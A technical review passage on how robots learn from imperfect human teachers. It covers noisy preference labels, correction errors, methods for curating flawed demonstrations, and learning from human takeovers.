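Q is the average return after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V is the average return from following the current policy from state s onward. If an action leads to a return of 0.6, its advantage, Q − V, is +0.3 for a robot that usually gets 0.3 from that state and −0.3 for one that usually gets 0.9. These two ratings would be contradictory in an algorithm that requires a fixed rating for each action. MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea with COACH, an algorithm that uses the ratings as estimates of advantage, and used it to teach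 a wheeled robot five behaviours.

The experiment shows clearly that the dog's earlier behaviour affects people's ratings, but it supports the exact formula less well. A dog that repeats its usual passable route has an advantage of about zero, yet the participants who saw this dog gave the lowest average rating. They may have been punishing it for failing to improve.

A teacher's beliefs about the robot could affect preference labels in a similar way. When a clip stops before the outcome is clear, the teacher has to guess what the robot would do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) models this guess as a belief about the robot's ability. Suppose one clip ends with the arm rushing a tilted peg towards the slot and another ends with a slow, straight approach. A teacher who thinks the robot can straighten the peg in time may prefer the fast clip. If the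 robot can't, the label favours a movement that leads to failure, even though the teacher saw both clips correctly. Longer clips that include the outcome should reduce this error.

### Missed and needless corrections

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured errors without relying on a debatable reward. Sixty people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and pushed the arm towards the right hole when they thought it needed help. The participants believed that the robot was learning from them, but it was following a script, so the researchers knew how each attempt would have ended without a correction. A weak robot would have succeeded on 25% of attempts and a competent one on 75%.

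| | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of uncorrected attempts that were failures, as reported | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| The same share, calculated from the first two rows | 26% | 1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that people judge a competent robot strictly and a weak one leniently. They had predicted the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot too much and the weak one too little.

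The last two rows of the table are inconsistent. The weak robot was heading for failure on 48 of its 64 attempts. If people missed 11.3% of those, they left about five failures uncorrected, along with about 16 successes rightly left alone. Failures would then make up 26% of the uncorrected attempts, rather than the table's 4.1%. Averaging over participants can't explain so large a gap.

One possible explanation is that the labels of the two conditions were switched in the analysis. The calculated shares would then be 8.5% for the weak robot and 3.7% for the competent one, close to the reported 7.1% and 4.1% once those labels are switched too. The researchers would also have been right to predict that people would miss more of the competent robot's failures and make more needless corrections to the weak one. The study is good evidence that a robot's competence changes how often people err,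 but the direction of the effect is uncertain until someone checks the raw data.

The same doubt applies to the reported finding that people stepped in about a second earlier with the competent robot, except when its movements were misleading. Wang and colleagues also tested "legible" motion, which exaggerates the arm's path so that an observer can tell early where it is going. It had no significant effect on how many corrections people missed or made needlessly, but each of the six groups had only ten people, which may have been too few to detect a moderate effect.

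### Delay and fatigue

People need time to react, and MacGlashan and colleagues cite a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds between an event and the feedback on it. Their wheeled robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so praise could arrive 6 to 24 decisions late and reward whatever the robot was doing by then. Their algorithm, COACH, compensates by assigning feedback to actions a fixed number of steps earlier. Preference labels on finished clips avoid the problem because the teacher can take as long as necessary to answer.

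The evidence on fatigue comes mainly from text labelling. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch. Runs of five or more also became more common, mostly for two of the annotators, in the batches where agreement between annotators fell fastest. This is consistent with people starting to repeat answers without thinking, but three annotators are too few to show how common the habit is.

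Most studies of robot teachers have been too short to show much fatigue. Cheng and colleagues' students finished in about 20 minutes, including waiting time. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people missed more corrections in the first half than in the second, so practice apparently mattered more than tiredness. We can infer little from either result about someone who spends many hours labelling pairs for a task like Button Press.

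### Which simulated teachers resemble people

Of the simulated teachers in the B-Pref benchmark, the one that errs mostly on close pairs has the best evidence behind it, from the labelling tests in *S-EPOA* and *CLARIFY*. That evidence is only partial because both tests scored people against a designed reward. There is no comparable evidence for the teacher that flips 10% of its labels at random. None of these studies found a constant error rate, and the runs of repeated labels in the sentiment study suggest that lapses cluster in time.

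Lee and colleagues added a short-sighted teacher because a person may remember the end of a clip best. None of these studies tested that reasonable assumption or measured when people would skip a pair or call it a tie. Cao and colleagues asked their volunteers to avoid ties, and *AlignDiff* left ties out of its measure of agreement. Li and colleagues' patterned teachers, such as the one that errs when movements are large, have not yet been compared with people either.

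Some researchers have trained the same method on both human and scripted labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected labels for arm tasks from four people without a robotics background. Its method scored 84.0 with scripted labels and 85.6 with human labels on opening a door, and 71.2 and 70.4 respectively on opening a drawer. On one walking dataset, the score fell from 108 with scripted labels to 91 with human labels. By contrast, *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one of the methods it tested did considerably worse with scripted labels than with human labels. A method can therefore do better with human labels than with labels from an error-free script.

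The benchmark's simulated teachers also judge clips by a reward that doesn't change as the robot improves. The people who trained the virtual dog raised their standards as it became more skilled, so success on the benchmark doesn't show that a method can learn from teachers like them.

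## Selecting the useful parts of flawed human demonstrations

Mistakes are often easier to find in demonstrations than in preference labels, because a missed grasp or a long detour is visible in the recording. Engineers can use such signs to drop or down-weight parts of the data, which researchers call curation. Unlike Counter-BC and similar methods, curation leaves the training objective unchanged. However, a clumsy recording may still contain something the robot needs.

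### Operators of different skill

Much of this work uses data from robomimic, a benchmark introduced in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Six people used their smartphones to steer simulated robot arms while watching a video feed. In robomimic, the two experienced operators are graded "better", the two adequate ones "okay" and the two inexperienced ones "worse".

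Skill mattered most on Transport, the hardest task that all six operators demonstrated. One arm takes a hammer out of a closed container and hands it to a second arm, which clears a piece of rubbish from a bin and puts the hammer there. The operators worked in pairs and recorded 50 demonstrations for each combination of skill grades. A pair of better operators took about 23 seconds per demonstration on average, and a pair of worse operators took about 39. The table gives the success rates of cloned policies with a memory of recent observations.

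| Pair of operators | Policy sees camera images | Policy receives exact positions |
|---|---|---|
| Better and better | 39.3% | 18.7% |
| Worse and better | 30.7% | 22.7% |
| Okay and better | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Okay and okay | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Worse and okay | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Worse and worse | 4.0% | 4.7% |

Success never rose above 7% without an operator graded "better". Including one was not always enough, since data from an "okay" and a "better" operator was much less useful than data from a "worse" and a "better" one. Each row comes from a single pair of people, so their personal habits may matter as much as their grades.

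Keeping only the better pair's 50 demonstrations made little difference when the policy worked from camera images, but it cut success sharply when the policy received exact positions. With images, all 300 demonstrations gave 42% success, hardly more than the 50 alone. With exact positions, all 300 gave 65%, compared with 19% for the 50.

Whether to keep a worse operator's demonstrations also depends on the type of policy, so an engineer can't decide from the operator's grade alone. On Square, in which the arm fits a square nut over a rod, Mandlekar and colleagues added 100 demonstrations by the worse operators to 100 by the better ones. When the policies used exact positions, the success rate fell from 59% to 47% for a policy without memory but rose from 66% to 73% for one with memory. When the policy with memory used images instead, its success rate went from 60% to 57%, which is within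 the variation between runs.

### Scoring demonstrations by how predictable they are

DemInf, a method from Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, scores demonstrations without any grades. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing the state S helps to predict the action A:

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the entropy of the actions in the whole dataset, and H(A | S) is the entropy that remains once the state is known. The difference is large when teachers' actions vary between states but are consistent within each state. Without the H(A) term, an arm that never moved would get the best possible score.

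Mutual information is an average over all recorded steps, to which each step contributes

ln( P(a | s) / P(a) )

Suppose the peg is left of the slot in half the recorded steps and right of it in the other half. Teachers move it towards the slot 90% of the time and away from it 10% of the time, so left and right moves are equally common overall. A step towards the slot then contributes ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59, and a slip, which is a step away, contributes ln(0.1 / 0.5) = −1.61. A ten-step demonstration averages 0.59 if it has no slips, 0.37 if it has one, and −0.07 if it has three. DemInf ranks them in that order and drops the lowest first.

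Real states and actions rarely repeat exactly, so DemInf compresses them into short lists of numbers and looks for near matches. For each recorded step, it finds the distance within which k other steps are similar in both state and action, with k between 5 and 7. It then counts the steps within that distance in state alone, n_s, and in action alone, n_a. Apart from constants, the step's score is

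−ψ(n_s + 1) − ψ(n_a + 1)

where ψ is a function close to the logarithm. If a teacher slips, most recordings of similar states show a different action. The search has to go further to find matches, both counts grow and the score falls.

DemInf averages these scores over a whole demonstration because even skilled teachers are unpredictable at some important moments. In the better operators' demonstrations of Square, the score was lowest while the gripper was closing on the nut, because the timing of the closing varies. A filter that dropped individual low-scoring steps would therefore remove many of the grasps.

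Hejna and colleagues tested DemInf on demonstrations from the RoboCrowd collection, in which novices used a two-armed robot to pick sweets out of bins. Some of the novices played with the robot for part of the recording. People graded these demonstrations from 0 to 3. DemInf removed low-grade recordings more consistently than the alternatives, many of which did little better than random selection. Policies trained on the half that DemInf ranked highest completed the task more often and moved better than policies trained on everything. However, each policy had only ten trials. The data also included expert demonstrations, and telling experts from novices is probably easier than finding a particular novice's mistakes.

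In another test, an operator loaded a dish rack or put a pen in a cup, deliberately dropping objects, taking detours or moving jerkily in half the demonstrations. On the dish rack, DemInf's ranking was as good as one based on the true labels. On the pen task, which had only 60 demonstrations, a policy trained on all of them did slightly better than one trained on DemInf's best 30. Those 30 were still far more useful than a random 30, so the bad recordings may have helped mainly by giving the network more images to learn from.

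DemInf assumes that every demonstration completes the task, and it can overrate pauses because a motionless arm is easy to predict. It also favors consistent actions, whether or not they are correct. If most teachers aim 3 mm too far to the right, the few who aim correctly look unpredictable and get lower scores.

### Scoring demonstrations by their effect on the robot

A different approach is to see how the robot performs and work out which demonstrations are responsible. In Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, a policy trained on all the data makes m trial runs. The score of a demonstration ξ is then, apart from a constant,

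(1/m) Σ_τ R(τ) · G(τ, ξ)

R(τ) is 1 if trial run τ succeeded and −1 if it failed. G(τ, ξ) estimates how much giving demonstration ξ more weight in training would raise the log-probability of the robot's actions in that run. A demonstration therefore scores high if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and low if it made the actions in failed runs more likely.

Retraining the policy once for every demonstration would give G directly but take far too long. CUPID estimates it with influence functions, which predict the effect of a small change in the training weights. Each pair of a trial step (s′, a′) and a demonstrated step (s, a) contributes

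−∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ K⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

Here ∇ℓ(s, a) is the gradient of the training loss on the demonstrated step, which shows how training on that step moves the network's weights. The other gradient shows how the probability of the robot's action changes when the weights move this way. The matrix K describes the curvature of the loss and corrects for some weights being easier to move than others.

The table ranks the three peg demonstrations described above by both methods. The values of G are invented. In this example, the robot often comes down slightly to one side, so the demonstration with a slip and a recovery helps it most.

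| Demonstration | DemInf score | G in successful run 1 | G in successful run 2 | G in failed run 1 | G in failed run 2 | CUPID score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slip | 0.59 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.025 |
| One slip and a recovery | 0.37 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Three slips | −0.07 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.10 |

Both methods rank the demonstration with three slips last, but CUPID ranks the one with a recovery above the flawless one. Its estimates of G can be rough because it only has to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones. The ranking settled after 25 to 50 trial runs on two of the simulated tasks and after 50 to 100 on Transport.

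Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on a real Franka arm, with 25 trial runs to compute the scores and 25 more to evaluate each new policy. One task was to tie a rope in a figure of eight around a cleat. Some of the 160 demonstrations were smooth, while others showed uneven progress and repeated attempts. Curation with CUPID raised success by an average of 38%, and adding a measure of demonstration quality raised success further.

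Two other tasks show that a quality filter can favour the wrong demonstrations even when none of them contains a mistake. In the first, the arm had to tuck a bin under a shelf. It slid the bin into place in 80 demonstrations and lifted it into position first in 40. The researchers then changed how the bin's weight was distributed, which made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time. With data curated by CUPID, the success rate was 84% to 88%. DemInf favoured the smoother sliding demonstrations, so the policy trained on its selection also kept sliding the bin.

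CUPID could learn from trial runs that all failed because it only had to identify which demonstrations had contributed least to the failures. A method that learns to distinguish successful runs from failed ones would have had no successful runs to learn from.

In the other task, the arm had to pull a book off a shelf, upwards if another book lay on top of it and straight out if not. In most demonstrations against a white background, the demonstrator pulled the book straight out, so the policy learned to do that whenever the background was white. CUPID raised success from 44% to 84%, while the quality filters made little difference. With 25 trials per policy, a gain this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

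QoQ, from Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, replaces the trial runs with about ten trusted demonstrations. Let g(s, a) be the gradient of log π(a | s), scaled to length 1. The score of a recorded step is

max over trusted steps (s′, a′) of g(s′, a′) · g(s, a)

A recorded step's score is close to 1 if training on it would change the network in nearly the same way as training on some trusted step. The score is the maximum over the trusted steps, so a grasping step only needs to resemble a trusted grasp, not also the trusted approach and release. In a banana-grasping task, taking the maximum worked better than averaging over all the trusted steps. QoQ averages the scores over each demonstration and keeps the demonstrations with the highest averages.

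The training data for that task were 60 successful demonstrations and 40 in which the gripper missed the banana. Policies trained on QoQ's selection succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the best rival selection method. In simulation, Lee and colleagues used a robomimic dataset in which one operator put a can in the right bin 100 times and threw it away 100 times. QoQ's policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best rival.

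These tests were easier than most real projects would be. QoQ kept exactly as many demonstrations as there were successes, a number the experimenters knew. Anyone who had noted which attempts missed the banana could have removed them without an algorithm. The results show that the score can detect failures, but they give less evidence about whether it can detect small mistakes inside successful demonstrations.

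QoQ can also use the robot's own attempts instead of trusted demonstrations. For a cabinet-opening task, it compared the training data with 5 successful and 15 failed attempts by an early policy, and subtracted the scores for resembling the failures. A policy trained on the selected data opened the cabinet more often than one trained on all the data. Used this way, QoQ is similar to CUPID and needs the same kind of trial runs.

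### Good and bad stretches of one recording

Scoring whole demonstrations can waste useful data, because a teacher may fumble one grasp in an otherwise excellent recording, and a failed attempt may begin with a perfect approach. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) find the bad stretches by looking at where teachers tried again. Their method, ReTVL (retry-supervised value learning), trains a value model, a network that uses recent images and an instruction to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1.

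Many value models learn progress from elapsed time. A frame halfway through a successful recording gets a target of 0.5, even if the arm has just dropped the block it was carrying. ReTVL uses such targets for most frames but not for those around a retry. There, a person marks only the moment when the correction begins, which is easier to agree on than where the mistake started or ended. The model then learns that frames before and after this moment should score higher than those close to it. For each such pair of frames, the loss is

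−w · ln σ( (V⁺ − V⁻) / T )

V⁺ is the estimate for the frame that should score higher, and V⁻ is the estimate for the other. The logistic function σ turns the difference between them into a probability, as the Bradley-Terry model does for two clips, and T controls how sharply the probability changes with that difference. The weight w shrinks as the higher-scoring frame gets further from the mark, because the correct order is less certain there.

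The finished model then sets the weight of each short stretch of actions in behaviour cloning. If the estimate changes by r over the stretch, and such changes have mean m and standard deviation d across the dataset, the weight is

(r − m + 2d) / 4d, limited to between 0 and 1

With m = 0.02 and d = 0.04, a fumbled grasp that lowers the estimate by 0.05 gets a weight of 0.06. A recovery that then raises the estimate by 0.08 gets a weight of 0.88.

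For each of four tasks on a real arm, the researchers marked retries in 30 recordings to train the value model. The model then weighted a separate set of 80 or 200 recordings that contained mistakes. The comparison method, RECAP-BC, weighted the same recordings with a value model that learned only from the number of steps left until success. The researchers tested each policy 20 times per task.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | RECAP-BC | ReTVL |
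|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack three blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

On each task, ReTVL beat RECAP-BC by only three or four successes in 20, which could be luck. Over all 80 trials, ReTVL succeeded 64 times and RECAP-BC 50, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly convincing. All three methods learned from the same recordings, so the gains came from the weights.

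Qin and colleagues also checked the value estimates on 20 new recordings per task. ReTVL assigned a higher value to the moments before a mistake than to the retry 74% of the time. The other value models did so at most 33% of the time, because their estimates tend to keep rising through a mistake. ReTVL was trained on this kind of comparison, so these results are weaker evidence than the success rates.

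### Measuring progress with a graph

Graph-reweighted behaviour cloning, or GR-BC, needs no marks for retries and no value model. In Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, the data include demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, successful or not, some with human takeovers. GR-BC turns all of this into something like a road map:

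1. It takes snapshots from every recording at regular intervals.
2. It links consecutive snapshots in a recording, at a cost equal to the number of steps between them.
3. It links snapshots from different recordings if they look alike from all three cameras and the gripper is open in both or closed in both. The cost rises with the visual difference.
4. It searches backwards from the successful endings to find the cheapest route from each snapshot to success.

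The cost of that route is R, the estimated number of steps remaining. Progress is p = 1 − R/R_max, limited to between 0 and 1, where R_max is a high value of R in the dataset. If p rises by Δ over a stretch of actions, the stretch gets a weight of

1 + β tanh(γΔ)

within fixed limits, where β and γ set the size of the bonus for progress. The weight is zero if Δ is too small or if progress dips too far along the way. Snapshots with no route to success also get zero.

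The table applies this to a demonstration in which the teacher knocks the peg askew and then straightens it. Each stretch lasts 20 steps, and the assumed values are R_max = 100, β = 0.5 and γ = 5.

| Stretch | Steps remaining, start to end | Δ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches the slot | 60 to 40 | +0.20 | 1.38 |
| Knocks the peg askew | 40 to 65 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Straightens the peg | 65 to 45 | +0.20 | 1.38 |
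| Hesitates | 45 to 40 | +0.05 | 1.12 |
| Starts the insertion | 40 to 20 | +0.20 | 1.38 |

The teacher took far more than 40 steps from the end of the approach, but the estimate is 40 because other recordings passed through a similar state and went straight on to success. Similarly, a good approach at the start of a failed attempt can get a positive weight if it links to a recording that succeeded.

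Li and colleagues tested the progress estimates on 100 stretches of successful recordings in which people had marked a step backwards. The estimate fell by enough to count as a detection in 92% of them, compared with 69% for the best of four learned progress models. It also identified all 30 failed attempts, while no other model identified more than 14. That result would be less impressive if the graph included those attempts, because GR-BC is given the outcome of every recording in the graph.

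The policies were VLA (vision-language-action) models, large networks that turn images and an instruction into robot actions. On four real tasks requiring precise manipulation, GR-BC reached 91% success after a few rounds of training, better than a single round of ordinary fine-tuning. Each round also added new attempts and human takeovers, so the extra data may explain part of the gain. DAgger and two other weighting methods are a fairer comparison because they also trained over several rounds, and GR-BC improved more consistently than any of them on precise assembly tasks.

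### What cleaning can take away

Removing clumsy demonstrations can make a robot perform worse. Agia and colleagues dropped robomimic demonstrations in order of the operators' grades, starting with the worst. The average grade of the remaining data rose steadily, but the policies succeeded less often on two of three tasks. On Square, dropping almost any demonstration hurt performance. On Lift, where the arm only has to pick up a cube, about 15% of the data was enough. Transport benefited from curation, and a policy trained on less than a third of the demonstrations did better than a published policy ten times its size trained on all 300.

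Hejna and colleagues had found that filtering improved results on Square. They used a simpler network that worked from images, whereas Agia and colleagues used diffusion policies that received exact positions. Either difference might explain the disagreement. A more capable policy may be less likely to copy a mistake and so may benefit more from the rest of the recording.

A flawed demonstration can be useful because it shows the robot how to recover from mistakes, which fluent teachers seldom need to do. In the simulated peg competition, an almost flawless teacher's demonstrations became far more useful after changes that included adding deliberate misalignments and recoveries.

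This is a good argument against discarding whole demonstrations, but it doesn't justify copying the slips. Behaviour cloning learns what to do in each state. From the slip, it learns to push an aligned peg out of line, and from the recovery, it learns to bring a misaligned peg back. Giving the slip zero weight stops the policy from learning the mistake, but it can still learn the correction because the misaligned state remains in the data as the start of the recovery. GR-BC may also give zero weight to a stretch that contains both the slip and the recovery, but this loses little, since another stretch that begins just after the slip contains the same recovery.

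ReTVL's results support this reply, since it improved on plain cloning by giving less weight to the mistakes in the same recordings. But teachers only show how to recover from their own mistakes, and the robot may make different ones. For example, a person who knocks the peg askew while hurrying doesn't show the robot how to recover from grasping it a few millimetres off. Human takeovers during the robot's own attempts show how to recover from the robot's mistakes, which is one reason GR-BC includes them.

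Slow, careful movement is harder to judge than a slip. GR-BC measures progress against the quickest route in the data, so if everyone aligns the peg slowly, careful alignment gets full weight. But if one hurried teacher dropped the peg straight in, that shortcut lowers the estimated steps remaining for every similar state, and careful alignment appears to make little progress. The graph counts steps but not the risk of failure, so it can reward a shortcut that succeeded by luck. A person could see the risk from several recordings of the same shortcut, including failed ones, but a search for the shortest route ignores the failures.

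### What each method needs

These methods also differ in how much extra work they require and in which mistakes can escape them.

| Method | What it scores | What it needs besides the recordings | Mistakes it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DemInf | Whole demonstrations | Nothing, if every demonstration succeeded | Mistakes most teachers share; long pauses |
| CUPID | Whole demonstrations | 25 to 100 trial runs and their outcomes | Mistakes that do no harm in the trial conditions |
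| QoQ | Whole demonstrations | About ten trusted demonstrations, or trial runs | Mistakes that the trusted demonstrations contain too |
| ReTVL | Short stretches | Marked retries in about 30 recordings per task, and outcomes | Mistakes the teacher never corrects |
| GR-BC | Short stretches | Outcomes, and recordings that pass through similar states | Detours that every recording takes |

DemInf takes the fewest resources to try and is a reasonable first step for data from novices. If a team already tests its policies on the robot, CUPID needs little more than a record of those tests, although calculating the scores takes about as much computing power as training the policy. Its selections also transfer to other networks to some extent. Data chosen for a small policy improved a large VLA model on both tasks tested. For long tasks in which most recordings contain both good and bad stretches,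 ReTVL or GR-BC makes better use of the data.

None of the three methods that score whole demonstrations determines how many to keep. In QoQ's banana task, success varied with the number kept, and Lee and colleagues recommend trying several. Each try requires training another policy and testing it on the robot, so a method that computes its scores without trial runs may still need them to choose the cut-off.

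The methods handle random slips best, since other recordings of the same situation usually show the right action. DemInf, ReTVL and GR-BC can miss a bias that most teachers share. CUPID could detect such a bias if it causes failures and some demonstrations don't have it. QoQ could detect it if the trusted demonstrations don't have it. Deliberate corruption would be harder to find. In the earlier example of an attack triggered by a red sticker, CUPID's trial runs would reveal the problem only if someone put such a sticker on the board.

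## Learning from people who correct the robot as it acts

The proofs that learning from interaction can outperform learning from recordings assume a teacher who provides an action for every state the robot reaches. A person supervising a real robot usually watches and takes over now and then, and can step in late, step in needlessly, fail to step in, or take over at the right moment but steer badly. Some recent methods cope with bad steering by learning from when the teacher steps in, which makes errors of timing and attention more harmful.

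### Good and bad feedback

In the simplest kind of live correction, the teacher only signals whether the last action was good or bad. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, measured how many random mistakes a robot can tolerate in such feedback. Their simulated robot keeps a score p(s, a) for each action in each state and favours actions with higher scores. The feedback f is +1 for good and −1 for bad, and it changes the score by

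p(s, a) ← p(s, a) + βf

where β sets the size of each change. Random mistakes with probability ε shrink the average change by the factor 1 − 2ε, as they do with preference labels, so learning can still succeed when ε is below one half.

A simulated teacher judged every step on two small tasks, sorting objects and navigating a maze. The table gives the number of steps needed for 99% of 1,000 training runs to learn the task.

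| Wrong feedback | Sorting | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 393 |
| 10% | 892 | 871 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 |
| 50% | Not learned | Not learned |

When 30% of the feedback was wrong, learning took 8 times as long on sorting and 14 times as long on the maze, compared with a factor of about 6 in the theory of uniform flips. The slowdown may be larger with live feedback because an early mistake also changes which actions the robot tries next. When the teacher also gestured to indicate the right action, sorting took only 643 steps at the same error rate, but the gestures were always correct.

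An error rate below one half is enough only if it holds in every state. A person who doesn't know the joint limits of a robot arm may keep praising a movement that the arm can't complete. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, presents a method called REPaIR for handling such structured mistakes. REPaIR estimates over time where the teacher is wrong. It needs a correct reward function for the task, but this can be as simple as a large reward for success and small penalties elsewhere.

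For each step that received feedback, REPaIR remembers the highest total reward of any attempt that included that step. Call this R, and let R_min and R_max be the lowest and highest such values so far. The trust in "good" feedback is

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

and the trust in "bad" feedback is 1 minus this. REPaIR keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust and ignores the rest. Suppose the teacher calls a certain downward movement of the peg bad, but one attempt that included it earned 95 on a scale from −100 to 100. Trust in the feedback is then 0.025. With a cut-off of 0.05, which the researchers used for two of their three algorithms, REPaIR reverses it.

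Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR on a simulated task of filling two bins, with a teacher who was always wrong in a randomly chosen share of states. They added it to three existing algorithms that each require the user to set how much to trust the teacher. When the feedback was correct in only 40% of states, REPaIR did significantly better than 80% to 100% of the possible trust settings. With perfect feedback, it did significantly worse than 30% to 60% of them. In a test on a real robot arm, with an object detector as the teacher, the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

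### Correcting for a teacher's habits

Lasting bias needs a different treatment because the teacher makes the same error each time, such as turning the wheel too late. *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022) estimates each teacher's habits and adjusts their corrections accordingly.

Each teacher first watches 16 prepared drives by a simulated car and turns a steering wheel to show what the car should do. A path planner and a controller provide the correct steering at every moment. From many people's responses, a network learns how typical habits distort corrections. It also learns a short list of numbers that describes each person's style, such as a tendency to oversteer or react late. On a new task, the network uses the teacher's steering shortly before and after each moment to estimate how far the recorded correction is from the right one. Including the steering after each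 moment should help with teachers who react slowly.

The researchers then had people teach the car to reach an orange ball without hitting obstacles. The car reached the ball more often with MIND MELD than with behaviour cloning or DAgger (p < 0.001 for each). But the new task resembled the calibration drives, so the test shows little about whether teachers' habits carry over to different tasks. The method also requires calibration tasks with known right answers, which are easier to produce for steering a car than for folding a towel.

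### RLIF treats a takeover as a penalty

People can often see that a robot is going wrong without knowing how to correct it. *RLIF* (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback; Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the teacher's decision to take over as a training signal. It gives the robot a reward of −1 on the step just before a takeover and 0 on every other step, and uses reinforcement learning to look for a policy that avoids takeovers. The teacher doesn't have to demonstrate good actions, and the engineer doesn't have to write a reward function for the task.

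Suppose the arm drifts right as it lowers the peg and presses the peg against the board. The teacher takes over, pulls the arm up and too far left, steers it back and lets go. The table compares how this attempt is used by RLIF and by HG-DAgger, the version of DAgger in which the teacher takes over. The last column shows the discounted sum of rewards from each step onwards, with a discount factor of 0.9.

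| Step | Who acts | What happens | HG-DAgger | RLIF reward | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot | Moves above the slot | Ignores it | 0 | −0.81 |
| 2 | Robot | Drifts right while descending | Ignores it | 0 | −0.9 |
| 3 | Robot | Presses the peg against the board | Ignores it | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Teacher | Pulls the arm up too far to the left | Copies it | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Teacher | Steers back above the slot | Copies it | 0 | 0 |
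| 6 | Robot | Inserts the peg | Ignores it | 0 | 0 |

HG-DAgger teaches the robot a clumsy way to get out of a jam, but not how to avoid the drift that caused it. With the original DAgger, the teacher would say what to do at each of the robot's steps, including step 2. The robot could then learn not to drift, but its skill would be limited by how well the teacher can steer.

RLIF at first assigns a low value to all three of the robot's opening steps. Suppose that on the next attempt the arm moves above the slot again and descends straight, and the teacher does not intervene. Reinforcement learning values a state by the best continuation found so far, so the value of step 1 rises while the value of the drift stays low. The robot learns to descend straight, which the teacher never demonstrated.

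Steps 4 and 5 also have a reward of 0, so RLIF does not learn that the teacher's movement was clumsy. If the robot copies that movement after a jam, only another takeover will penalize it.

### How far a robot can surpass its teacher

Luo and colleagues' simulated teacher steers with a policy and judges actions with a separate value function, so it can judge well but steer badly. At each step, it compares the robot's action with the one it would take itself. It takes over with a probability of about 0.95 if the robot's action scores clearly worse on the value function, and about 0.05 otherwise. As a result, it randomly misses some moments when it should take over and takes over at others when it shouldn't. Another simulated teacher takes over at random moments, whatever the robot is doing.

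The table gives results for a simulated hand that turns a pen and for two simulated robots that walk or hop. The pen scores are success rates. On the other tasks, a score of 100 matches a strong reference policy.

| Task | Teacher's own score | RLIF, takeovers based on judgement | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
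| Walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With the weak walking teacher, the robot scored about five times as much as the teacher when takeovers were well judged, and about the same when they were random. Most of the useful information therefore came from the timing of the takeovers. When Luo and colleagues gave the same teacher a value function trained on data from a very poor policy, the robot's score fell from 103 to 34. Copying the teacher's actions can still work well if the teacher is skilled. HG-DAgger, which does this, scored 113 when the best walking teacher took over at random for 85% of the steps.

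However, every run began with 10 to 50 recordings of an expert policy, so the robot was not learning from its weak teacher alone. RLIF stored these recordings with a reward of 0, the best possible value in this scheme. Cloning them alone scored 54 on the pen task, 44 on walking and 65 on hopping. HG-DAgger started from the same recordings, so the comparison between methods is reasonable, but the results don't show that a robot can surpass its teacher by learning from takeovers alone.

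The simulated teacher also objects only to actions worse than its own, so a robot that copied it exactly would trigger few takeovers. Luo and colleagues' proof assumes a more demanding teacher, who also compares the robot with a reference policy that may be better than the teacher's own. If this teacher's decisions to step in are right more than half the time, the learned policy's shortfall from the best possible return is at most

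min(shortfall of the reference policy, shortfall of the teacher's policy) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here δ is how much worse an action must be before the teacher reacts, ε measures how often the learned policy differs from those two policies, and γ is the discount factor. The bound for DAgger has the same form but includes only the teacher's shortfall. RLIF's guarantee is therefore never worse than DAgger's, and it is better if the teacher can recognise behaviour that they can't produce.

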